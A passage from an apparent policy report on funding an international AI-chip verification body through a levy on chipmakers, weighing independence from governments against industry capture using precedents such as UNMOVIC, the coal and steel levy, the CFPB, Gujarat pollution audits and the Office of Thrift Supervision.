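The charge has been an unreliable source of income. In July 2026 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had shipped only a "trivial" quantity of H200s to China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In the quarter to October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. It then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter assumes no sales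 of data-centre computing products to China.

If the government collected 25 percent of the full $2.4 billion, it received $600 million, enough to pay for more than a year of inspections at $500 million a year. The real sum could be lower, because customs officers charge a tariff on the declared import value, not on what the Chinese customer eventually pays. Three months later, the expected income from Nvidia was zero. Unlike the US government, an inspectorate that had hired staff based on that income could not easily absorb the loss.

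The Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s, Cameron reports, so a lack of permits was not the problem. At $31,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 77,000 chips, or 13 percent of the number approved. Huang put the Chinese market that Nvidia has left at about $100 billion a year. A worldwide levy would bring in much steadier revenue than a charge on sales to one country, since Nvidia's total sales grew 20 percent in the same quarter.

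Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected to the principle, saying that the government should not gamble with national security to raise revenue. The Tax Policy Center warns that firms could use political influence to win exemptions. A treaty could reduce both risks by setting one rate for everyone and keeping the power to approve sales separate from the revenue they bring in.

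### American law and international taxes

The constitutional ban on export taxes limits how the United States could collect a levy but does not rule one out. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax as it applied to exports. The tax was 0.125 percent of the cargo's value, the same rate as the illustrative chip levy. The government defended it as a fee for using the ports, but the Court held that a cargo's value was a poor measure of port use. A percentage levy on exported chips would probably fail for the same reason.

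A general tax on manufacturing is safer. In *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), the Court upheld a tax on cheese even though the cheese was made for export. A registration fee on chips installed in the United States would be safer still, because it doesn't involve exports. Chips that go directly from Taiwan to a foreign server factory never leave an American state, so the ban on export taxes may not protect them either.

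Congress would have to act more than once. Two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve a treaty. The levy would almost certainly need a separate tax law, because bills to raise revenue must begin in the House of Representatives. Without a permanent appropriation, Congress would also have to vote every year to spend the money.

American politicians have long opposed international taxes. A 1999 law that set terms for paying American debts to the UN required the government to certify that the UN had not taxed Americans or formally promoted a plan to do so. The law made an exception for the World Intellectual Property Organization, which gets most of its money from fees paid by patent and trademark applicants. The law applied only to those debts and would not stop Congress from accepting a chip levy, but the exception suggests that Congress objects less to a fee for a service than to a tax.

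The Trump administration's opposition has been stronger. In January 2025 it declared that an international agreement on minimum corporate taxes had no force in the United States unless Congress adopted it. That October it threatened penalties against countries that supported a charge on shipping emissions, and members of the UN's shipping agency put off their decision on the charge for a year.

The same administration demanded half the proceeds from Nvidia's H200 sales to China, so it is willing to charge chipmakers when the money goes to the US Treasury. Supporters of a levy would have to persuade it, or a later administration, to let a much smaller sum go to inspectors it does not control.

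## Whether income from a levy frees inspectors from governments

The main political argument for a levy is that it would make inspectors more independent. It has three steps:

1. A government that can withhold money from inspectors can punish them for findings it dislikes.
2. A levy removes that power, because firms pay instead of governments.
3. Inspectors who do not fear for their budget report more freely.

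Governments have used money to put pressure on international organisations. A levy can stop any single government from doing so, unless it collects the levy itself. But governments acting together can still take the money away, and they have other ways to control inspectors, such as choosing their chief or refusing to let them in.

### Threats to inspectors' money

One of the clearest threats to withhold funding was against the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove the organisation's director-general, José Bustani, and warned that it might withhold its contribution, 22 percent of the budget, if he stayed. American officials accused Bustani of bad management. He said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the organisation, which would have opened the country to his inspectors. The members voted him out that April. An international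 tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages.

A government's motive for paying late is often hard to establish. China and the United States left the IAEA short of cash in 2026, but they also pay other UN bodies late, so the delay alone does not show that they were punishing inspectors.

Inspectors do not always give in, either. In March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic. Both statements undercut the American case for war, although the United States paid about a quarter of the agency's regular budget. Two years later Washington opposed a third term for ElBaradei, but gave up when other members would not support its opposition. In both disputes the United States tried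 to replace the person in charge, and it could have done so just as easily if a levy had paid for the inspections.

### Two inspectorates in Iraq

The closest precedent for a weapons inspectorate with its own income comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons. UNSCOM found much more than Iraq had admitted, including evidence in 1995 of a fairly extensive biological weapons programme, according to The Washington Institute's *From UNSCOM to UNMOVIC* (2000). UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and Iraq did not let it return. A Security Council panel reported in March 1999 that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programs has been eliminated".

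By then UNSCOM had lost much of its credibility. It relied mainly on staff lent and paid by governments, and critics accused it of bias and of letting Western intelligence agencies use it to spy on Iraq. These allegations led the Security Council to replace UNSCOM, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, a chapter of the British inquiry into the Iraq war.

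The successor, UNMOVIC, had different rules. Its *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000) made most staff UN employees, who could not take instructions from any government. Outside experts who joined an inspection team also got UN contracts. Governments could still offer experts free of charge, but only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval. National intelligence agencies could give UNMOVIC information but could not expect any in return.

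UNMOVIC's money came from Iraqi oil sales. Under UN sanctions, buyers of Iraqi oil paid into a UN escrow account, and the UN divided the money between humanitarian supplies, war reparations and its own costs. The inspectors' share was 0.751 percent, according to the UN Board of Auditors' *Report of the Board of Auditors* (2008). UN News' *At Iraq's request, Security Council transfers funds to nuclear watchdog agency* rounds this to 0.8 percent.

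#### Separating the money from the staffing rules

UNMOVIC is not proof that independent income produces independent inspectors, because its predecessor, UNSCOM, also had oil income during its last two years in Iraq, when much of the alleged spying took place. The oil-for-food programme began in December 1996, and the Security Council resolution behind it allowed oil revenue to cover UNSCOM's operating costs.

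| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Existed | 1991–1999 | 1999–2007 |
| Operating costs | Frozen Iraqi assets and contributions from governments, then also oil revenue from 1996 | Oil revenue |
| Staff | Mainly lent and paid by governments | Mostly UN employees |
| Intelligence | Accused of helping Western agencies | Received information but gave none |
| Security Council's role | Broad guidelines | Closer supervision |
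| Inspected in Iraq | 1991–1998 | November 2002 to March 2003 |

The change in staffing and intelligence rules explains UNMOVIC's better reputation more directly than the oil money does, but the money made the staffing rules affordable. An inspectorate that cannot pay its own experts has to borrow them. UNSCOM borrowed staff and also owed Germany $24.5 million for services, a debt the UN did not settle until 2007, more than eight years after UNSCOM's last inspection. A levy would help a chip verification body in the same way if it covered every inspector's salary, but inspectors would still depend on whoever paid them if it covered only travel and equipment.

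#### An income with no connection to the work

The oil revenue gave UNMOVIC far more than it needed. At first the Security Council let Iraq sell up to $1 billion of oil every 90 days, so the inspectors' share could not exceed about $30 million a year. In 1998 it raised the limit to $5.256 billion every 180 days, or at most $80 million a year for the inspectors. In December 1999 it removed the limit. The Council made these changes mainly to pay for more humanitarian supplies, not because inspections had become more expensive, and no inspectors were in Iraq when it removed the limit.

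Income could also fall for reasons unrelated to inspections. UN News reported in *UN’s humanitarian effort in Iraq suffers severe budget gap* that Iraqi oil exports fell from an average of more than two million barrels a day in 2000 to less than one million. Iraq had no say over the inspectors' share, but it could stop selling oil, as it did for a month in 2002 to protest Israel's actions in the West Bank. UNMOVIC could absorb such losses because it spent so little.

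The last sale of oil under the programme was on 20 March 2003, the day the American-led invasion began. The inspectors had left two days earlier and never returned, but UNMOVIC kept operating on its savings for another four years. In 2005 it still cost $1 million a month, according to The Washington Times (2005). RFE/RL reported that Iraq's ambassador to the UN called the inspectors "irrelevant" and asked for about $400 million in leftover oil money.

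#### Who controlled the account

The Security Council controlled UNMOVIC's account and could spend the money on other things. In June 2005, at a meeting that lasted five minutes (UN Information Service, 2005), it moved $200 million to Iraq's development fund and set aside $20 million for the country's unpaid UN dues (Leopold, Reuters, 2005). The Council later used more of the inspectors' savings to pay what Iraq owed the IAEA. Even after the 2005 transfers, the account held $114 million at the start of 2006, enough for more than nine years at UNMOVIC's 2005 rate of spending.

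No single government could have taken UNMOVIC's money. The United States controlled access to Iraq after the invasion and kept UNMOVIC out, but it needed the Security Council's agreement to close the body. Russia wanted the inspectors to certify that Iraq had disarmed before that happened. The Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate only in June 2007, with Russia abstaining, and most of the remaining money went to Iraq.

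UNMOVIC's funding was therefore well protected from one hostile government but not from the Council as a whole. The protection also depended on unusual conditions, since Iraq had lost a war and could not legally export oil without the UN's permission. By contrast, the United States and Taiwan would have to agree to a chip levy, and the United States could later repeal the law authorizing it.

#### Did UNMOVIC report more freely?

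UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections in less than four months and supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range. Its chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, criticised Iraq for failing to account for old weapons but did not say that Iraq still had them. In March 2003 Blix told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq that month, and neither international inspectors nor American forces found the weapons.

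Blix and ElBaradei both reported findings that suited neither Iraq nor Washington, and did so at the same meetings, although oil money funded Blix's inspectorate and ElBaradei's agency depended on assessed contributions. With only two inspectorates to compare, both led by strong-minded men, there is no good reason to attribute Blix's independence mainly to the oil money.

The money also did not stop governments from interfering in other ways. According to The Washington Institute, some members of the Security Council tried to placate Iraq in 2000 by pressing Blix not to appoint experienced arms control specialists. The Institute adds that UNSCOM had also been financially independent, and that its weakness was shaky political support. The Institute overlooks the salaries that governments paid to UNSCOM's staff, but it is right about the politics. UNSCOM found its most important evidence while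 it was supervised less closely than UNMOVIC ever was.

### The coal and steel levy

An international body has charged private firms before. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded by six Western European states, managed a common market in coal and steel from 1952. The Treaty of Paris let its executive, the High Authority, charge firms a levy on the value of the coal and steel they produced. Firms paid the High Authority directly, so national parliaments did not have to approve the money each year.

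The High Authority could set the levy rate on its own up to 1 percent. For a higher rate it needed a two-thirds majority in the Council, where the six governments sat. The Authority could add up to 5 percent to a firm's bill for each quarter of delay. Its inspectors had the same powers over firms as each country's own tax officials, so they could check the production figures on which the levy depended.

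The High Authority's levy never reached the limit. It started at 0.3 percent in January 1953 and rose to 0.9 percent by July, then fell to 0.35 percent in 1957 and 0.2 percent in 1962. Even the lowest of these rates was higher than the 0.125 percent that would raise $500 million from chips. The income also made the High Authority a credible borrower, and in 1954 the United States lent it $100 million.

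A secure income did not let the High Authority overrule governments. In the late 1950s unsold coal piled up at the mines as customers turned to oil and cheap imports. In 1959 the High Authority wanted to declare a "manifest crisis", which would have allowed it to limit production. It had enough money to run the scheme, but it needed the Council's consent, and France, West Germany and Italy refused.

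In 1967, governments also merged the High Authority into the European Commission and moved the Authority's administrative costs into a general budget that they controlled. The levy continued until the Commission reduced it to zero in 1998, four years before the treaty expired.

The High Authority regulated companies, so its history is weak evidence of whether inspectors would be willing to accuse a government that was hiding weapons or chips. It does show that an international levy can work for decades when firms pay directly and the treaty sets a maximum rate. Such a levy would be a real improvement on waiting for state contributions, even if it gave the inspectors no new powers.

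### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The American experience since 2025 is more discouraging. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) supervises companies that offer mortgages, student loans and other financial products. Most federal agencies need Congress to approve their funding every year, but the CFPB draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The CFPB's director decides how much is "reasonably necessary", up to a legal maximum.

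If an agency has an annual budget, either chamber of Congress can stop its money by failing to approve it, but the CFPB's money continues unless Congress passes a law to stop it. Lenders argued that this violated the Constitution, and an appeals court agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd* (2024) rejected that argument by seven votes to two. It held that a valid appropriation needs only a law that names the source of the money and its purpose, and does not have to expire each year.

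The CFPB survived the most serious legal attack on its funding, but it lost much of its capacity within two years. President Trump dismissed its director and in February 2025 made Russell Vought, the White House budget chief, its acting head. Vought called the bureau's reserves excessive and said he would not ask for more money that year. In July Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses. After adjustment for rising labour costs, that reduced the limit for 2025 from $823 million to $446 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2025).

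The administration then argued that the CFPB could not lawfully request any money while the Federal Reserve was making a loss. A court ordered Vought to request it anyway. By September 2026, three judges had found the attempt to halt the funding unlawful (Berry 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

The courts protected the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding better than its work. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a December 2026 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the bureau had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It had started one new case since changing its priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. Almost 40 percent of its staff retired or left voluntarily between January 2025 and July 2026.

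The bureau's leaders also planned to cut the workforce by 67 percent. In July 2026 a judge approved an agreement to pause the layoffs until the Senate confirmed a permanent director (Berry 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). In September a Senate committee voted along party lines to send the president's nominee to the full chamber (Williams 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*).

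The lower limit on funding cannot explain most of this. The CFPB had already received $494 million for the 2025 financial year, $48 million more than the new maximum, and had $115 million in reserve at the end of September 2025. The law firm Covington's *What's Next for CFPB After Big Beautiful Funding Cuts* (2025) predicted that the lower limit would have little short-term effect of its own, because the administration already planned to shrink the bureau.

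A chip verification body set up by a treaty with many members would be safer in one respect, because no election could give one government control of it, whereas one party can take control of both the US presidency and Congress. But if the United States and China ran the body alone at first, as Scher and colleagues propose, the director they chose could request little money, spend little and order few inspections, however much the levy raised.

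### Other forms of control

Political scientists often describe an international organisation as an agent and its member governments as principals that have given it a task. The principals can control the agent through its budget, but also by setting its mandate, choosing its leader and requiring it to report to them. If they lose one of these controls, they can rely more on the others.

When the Security Council created UNMOVIC to inspect Iraq, it gave itself a larger role in managing the inspectors than it had had with UNSCOM. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, had to report every three months and consult a college of 16 commissioners before submitting each written report, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* (2002). The extra supervision was partly meant to prevent a repeat of the UNSCOM spying scandal, not simply to weaken the inspectors' independence.

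An international organisation also has more freedom when its member governments disagree, but if it is funded annually, their disagreement can leave it without a budget. A levy that continues until members vote to change it is more secure during a disagreement, because a vote to change it is less likely to pass. A chip verification body would benefit most from such a levy when the United States and China were quarrelling and most likely to block each other's budget proposals.

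Research on existing organisations doesn't show that funding alone determines how freely they speak. Daugirdas compared the UN human rights office and WHO, which both rely heavily on voluntary money but differ in how openly they criticise governments. Graham's distinction between compulsory and voluntary contributions is more useful here. A levy resembles a compulsory contribution, but gives individual members no chance to pay late. It would weaken the power of the United States or China acting alone, but leave the power of the whole membership largely intact.

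### Budget control as accountability

Governments have good reasons to want control over an inspectorate's money. Inspectors can waste it, pursue the wrong targets or misuse the secrets they learn, as UNSCOM's critics alleged. Voters cannot remove the head of an international organisation as they can a government. The Congressional Research Service notes that annual budgets let elected officials review an agency's performance and change its priorities, and that independence generally makes agencies less accountable to them.

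The UN had this argument in the 1980s, after the US Congress voted in 1985 to withhold part of the country's dues until the largest contributors had more influence over the budget. The following year a group of 18 experts said members took part in planning the budget too late and too superficially. The General Assembly then accepted that members should participate "from its early stages and throughout the process", according to a United Nations legal record. Supporters of tighter control expected it to make governments more willing to back the organisation. An inspectorate also needs governments' support, because it depends on them for intelligence and access.

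Governments would probably have closed UNMOVIC sooner if they, rather than Iraq, had been paying the $1 million a month it cost. The UN also spent $38 million of Iraqi oil money in four years on an inquiry into mismanagement of the oil-for-food programme. Iraq objected to both expenses, but it had no vote on the Security Council, and the governments that did vote had little reason to save money that was not theirs.

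The governments able to contribute most to a chip verification body would also have the most to hide from its inspectors. The United States and China would be voting on money for inspections of their own data centres, whereas a parliament that controls a health agency's budget is not usually the subject of the agency's work. If either government cut the body's funding soon after an unwelcome report, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had good reason to save money or was punishing the inspectors.

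An organisation can also be held to account without annual control over its money. The CFPB's director needs Senate confirmation and normally testifies to Congress twice a year, and outside auditors check the bureau's accounts. According to House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Leads First Democratic Hearing Since November’s Landslide Victory* (2026), the bureau's inspector general found in November 2026 that it had followed its procedures under its previous director. This is a partisan summary, but a Republican had requested the investigation.

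There are strong reasons for a chip verification body to have audits, a spending limit and a way to remove a bad director. Letting each large government decide every year whether to pay is much harder to justify, because governments under inspection could use that power to punish the body as well as to oversee it. Whether chip companies would gain too much influence if they paid instead is a separate question.

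### Money does not open doors

The Security Council insisted that UNMOVIC be allowed to go anywhere in Iraq immediately and without conditions. But Iraq did not accept the resolution that created UNMOVIC, and inspectors could not begin work there until 27 November 2002, nearly three years after the Council had voted. The inspectors left on 18 March 2003. UNMOVIC existed for about seven and a half years but could inspect Iraq for only 111 days, or 4 percent of that time.

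Iraq kept UNSCOM inspectors out of certain sites, and in 1997 the Security Council condemned these repeated refusals in a resolution listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*. Neither these refusals nor the IAEA's loss of access in Iran in June 2025 had anything to do with the inspectors' budgets. A government that could no longer cut a chip inspectorate's money could still refuse visas, close a data centre to visitors or declare it a military site, and any of these would hurt an inspection more than a late payment.

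A levy could help the body keep its inspectors ready while a country refuses to admit them. UNMOVIC recruited and trained staff while Iraq was keeping them out, and it began inspections 19 days after the Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply. If governments had been asked to pay for idle inspectors every year, they might have dismissed them long before then. A chip inspectorate with a steady income could keep its staff ready in the same way, but until the country let them in, nobody would be checking whether its chips were still where the registry listed them.

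## Whether payment by the chip industry captures the inspectors

An inspecting body is captured when it serves the interests of those it inspects or those who pay it. Under a chip levy, the companies being inspected and the companies paying would largely be the same, so inspectors might come to depend on Nvidia instead of governments.

Experience elsewhere suggests that industry funding alone does not usually cause capture. The danger is greatest when companies can choose who inspects them. A compulsory levy does not give them that choice, but they could still gain influence if the verification body had to negotiate the levy's terms with them.

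Chip companies would care much more about the inspectors' decisions than about the levy. Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the quarter to October 2026. At that rate, it would earn $450 million, its yearly payment if it covered that much of a $500 million budget, in about thirteen hours. Raising a fabrication cap by 1 percent would add about $4 billion a year to the industry's sales at current prices, eight times the whole budget. Companies would therefore try to influence the inspectors whoever paid them, and a levy would increase the risk of capture only if it gave the companies a new way to succeed.

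### Three routes to capture

A company can threaten to withhold its money or take its business elsewhere. Under a compulsory levy, the threat works only if the company can escape the charge. It might move to a country outside the agreement, find another inspector whose approval is just as good, or persuade its own government to stop collecting. If all the money goes into one pool, the company must also pay enough that losing its money would hurt the whole body, because no inspector's salary is tied to a particular payer.

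Nvidia would be big enough to hurt the body by leaving, but it could not easily leave. It relies on TSMC's factories, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require any plant that inspectors cannot track to stop making AI chips. A lawsuit is a more realistic threat. If Nvidia disputed its bill and a court let it stop paying until the case ended, the body could run out of money without anyone breaking the law.

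Capture can also happen without any pressure from companies, if the body's income rises with chip sales and its staff come to want more chips sold. This can happen only if the levy rate stays the same when sales rise, the body keeps the extra money, and its staff have some influence over how many chips members allow. Recalculating the rate every year to match an agreed budget would largely remove this incentive.

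Finally, companies can win a say over fees, priorities or staff, but only if someone with power over those matters needs their cooperation. Members can write a levy rate into a treaty without asking Nvidia. But if the levy expired every few years, or if only Nvidia's engineers could explain how to measure a new chip's computing power, the company would have something to bargain with.

Staff are harder to protect from industry influence. The body would have to recruit many of its experts from the chip companies, and some inspectors would hope to return to better-paid jobs there. Using state contributions instead of a chip levy would not change that, although a larger budget could pay for better salaries.

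### How much one company would pay

Payer concentration is the share of a body's income that comes from its largest payer or few largest payers. It is high at the IAEA and would be higher at a body funded by chip levies. The table applies each payer's share to a budget of $500 million.

| Source of income | Largest payers | Share | Annual bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions on the IAEA's scale | United States | 25% | $125 million |
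| Contributions on the IAEA's scale | China | about 19% | $96 million |
| Levy on designers' sales | Nvidia | 84–90% | $420–450 million |
| Levy on factories | TSMC | about 90% | $450 million |
| Fee on installed computing power | Five cloud companies together | 71% | $355 million |

The higher figure for Nvidia, about 90 percent of the AI accelerator market, comes from *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The lower figure is Nvidia's data-centre sales over the past four quarters, about $335 billion, divided by the working estimate of $400 billion for the whole market. AMD, the second-largest GPU maker, had quarterly data-centre sales of $6.7 billion, less than a tenth of Nvidia's.

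Nvidia's share may fall. Google and Amazon now sell their own chips to other companies, and about 150 firms are developing more than 200 kinds of AI chip, according to Huxiu. But the big cloud companies still spend most of their capital budgets on Nvidia's products. Designing a treaty on the assumption that Nvidia will soon face strong competition would be a considerable risk.

The choice of levy base also affects how much each company pays. Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin, whereas Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* values Google's chips at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom, because Google has mostly used them itself. Compared with a levy on chip value, a charge on each chip or unit of computing power would move part of the bill from Nvidia to Google and Amazon. The size of this shift is hard to predict because most of Epoch AI's sales estimates could be off by a factor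 of about 1.5 in either direction.

Broadening a factory levy would not end its reliance on one company. TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of the world's contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC would therefore owe almost three-quarters of the money even if governments charged every chip that contract manufacturers made, including those in phones and cars.

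A fee on chip owners would spread the burden most widely. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. That averages 14 percent each, less than the share China pays at the IAEA. But all five companies are American, so the US government could pressure them all at once.

A dispute costs the body more when one company pays most of the levy. If Nvidia paid nothing for six months while a court heard its case, the body would lose between $210 million and $225 million. Nvidia would also not need to organise other companies before lobbying for a lower rate, because it would get most of the benefit itself.

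### When companies can choose their inspector

The best evidence on what happens when companies hire their own inspectors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Many industrial plants there must submit a yearly pollution audit, and each plant traditionally chose and paid its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

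Under the old system, plants could shop for a lenient auditor despite several formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, but an honest audit cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

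The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning.
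- In the second year they linked pay to accuracy, so that auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit.

Repeat measurements by engineers at some of the control plants showed how unreliable audits were under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7 percent of readings above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 percent above it. Auditors reported 73 percent of particle readings just below the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be complying.

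Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants assigned to them than at those that had hired them. The improvement was therefore not simply due to better firms joining the experiment.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the average effect, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limited the influence of the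 highest readings.

#### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the repeat checks or the accuracy bonus. The sample was too small to test each one separately. The bonus probably had some effect of its own, because reported pollution in the treatment group rose by 0.26 standard deviations when it began. But that comparison was not randomised, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the rise. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some of the changes would fail alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, paying the auditors from a central pool would not stop plants from looking for lenient ones.

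The experiment shows that inspectors report more honestly when the inspected company neither chooses nor pays them and somebody checks their work. But the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the plants did not pay for these audits even indirectly. The experiment therefore did not test whether inspectors would have been equally honest if a compulsory levy on the plants had funded the pool.

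A chip verification body that employed its own inspectors would avoid the worst features of Gujarat's old audit system, because it would assign inspectors to sites itself and pay them the same salary whatever they found. It would still have to pay for repeat checks. Governments would also have to punish violations, since Gujarat's plants reduced their pollution under a regulator that, in the year before the experiment, had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them.

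#### A bank that could change its regulator

The US Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) shows how companies can gain a choice over which public authority supervises them. The OTS supervised savings banks and was funded by their fees. Banks could change their regulator by changing the type of licence they held, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did when it moved to the OTS in 2007. When a large bank switched, its previous regulator lost the fees that bank had paid.

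Washington Mutual, with $300 billion in assets, was the largest bank under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), according to a statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The bank paid the OTS at least $30 million a year, or 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue. Between 2004 and 2008 the OTS recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank but took no formal enforcement action, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*. The bank collapsed in September 2008.

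The agency's examiners had found the problems, but its leaders did not act on them. InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu* (2010) reports that the head of the OTS, John Reich, called the bank his "biggest constituent". National Mortgage News' *WaMu Policing Slammed in Senate Hearing* describes how the agency also resisted when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, tried to take a tougher line.

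The FDIC was also funded by banks, through the premiums it charged for insuring their deposits. But banks could not realistically go without its insurance, and it would have had to repay Washington Mutual's depositors if the bank failed. The two agencies' different behaviour suggests that the bank's ability to leave, and who would bear the cost of its failure, mattered more than its payments. Other explanations are possible. Many American regulators were lenient before the financial crisis, and Reich may have believed in light regulation regardless of its effect on the agency's income.

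Nvidia's share of a chip levy would be about six times as large as Washington Mutual's share of the Office of Thrift Supervision's income, but Nvidia, unlike Washington Mutual, could not switch to another regulator. That could change if companies were allowed to use a certificate from an American or Chinese inspectorate instead of the body's approval, because they could then choose the more lenient inspector.

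#### A mining company that found another licence

A company can sometimes leave an international body too. The International Seabed Authority, created under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, controls mining in international waters. The Metals Company (TMC) holds exploration contracts with it through two subsidiaries, but also asked the United States, which never joined the convention, for permits covering many of the same areas. The US government relies on its own 1980 law, but whether that law can authorise such mining under international law is disputed.

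The Authority did not back down. In July 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether the company was still complying with its contracts, and in June 2026 the two subsidiaries took the Authority to an international tribunal, complaining of unfair treatment, according to NationofChange's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). At the fee charged in 2021, losing both contracts would cost the Authority only $160,000 a year. The much greater threat was that other companies would follow TMC, leaving the Authority little to regulate.

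A company that wanted to escape chip inspections would need a powerful government's help. The number of chips a non-member country could supply would matter more than the levy it charged, and few countries could supply many.

### When income depends on activity

The International Seabed Authority also shows how a regulator can come to rely on the industry it oversees. Its members pay most of its budget through assessed contributions. In 2013 they added an annual charge of $47,000 per exploration contract to cover the cost of supervision, according to the Authority's *Status of implementation of the decision of the Assembly* (2015). Income from the charge grew quickly (International Seabed Authority, 2025).

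| | 2013 | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 11 | 27 | 29 | 29 |
| Annual charge per contract | $47,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Estimated cost per contract | $52,182 | $63,908 | $80,308 | $80,308 |
| Share of the Authority's budget | 7% | 18% | 18% | 25% |

The International Seabed Authority's charges to contractors never exceeded the estimated cost of supervision, so an extra contract brought more work but no surplus. No contractor paid much of the total either, as each contract supplied less than 1 percent of the budget in 2021. The Authority is small, with a projected budget of $27.2 million for 2025 and 2026 together (International Seabed Authority, 2024).

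Mining itself would create a stronger incentive. Under the convention, member states pay for the Authority's administration only until it has enough income from other sources, in practice mostly mining. Its staff therefore have a financial reason to want mining to begin, as well as a legal duty to organise it. Critics accused the previous secretary-general, Michael Lodge, of being too close to mining companies, which he denied, and members voted him out in 2024. The dispute concerned his conduct and does not show that the contract charges influenced him. A chip verification body should not have a comparable reason to want more chips.

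Charging for each inspection creates a different problem. The chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, gets most of its money from assessed contributions, but states that have declared chemical weapons or factories for making them must also reimburse it for inspecting them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*. This seems fair, because the countries that create the work pay for it.

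In practice the money arrived late. GAO auditors found that in June 2002 inspected states owed the OPCW more than $2 million for inspections over the previous two years, including more than $1.4 million owed by the United States. The OPCW had also overestimated how much it would receive, which, along with unpaid contributions and underestimated staff costs, contributed to a deficit of more than $2.8 million in 2000. OPCW (2020) and OPCW (2024) still list unpaid inspection bills.

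These debts do not show that the OPCW went easier on the countries that owed it money. Late payment is a cash problem, and the United States was often late with its ordinary contributions too. But billing a country for each inspection gives it a reason to want fewer inspections and something to dispute after each one. Owners would owe a levy on chips however often inspectors came, so they could not save money by keeping inspectors away.

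### When companies negotiate the terms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets a much larger share of its income from its industry than the Seabed Authority does. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help the agency hire people to review new medicines. BioSpace's *Threat to FDA User Fees Program Could Set US Back 35 Years* reports that user fees provided $3.3 billion of the FDA's $6.9 billion budget in 2025, or 48 percent. *Yale experts urge reforming* (Hayes, 2025) reports that the fees paid for 69 percent of its work on conventional chemical drugs in 2024.

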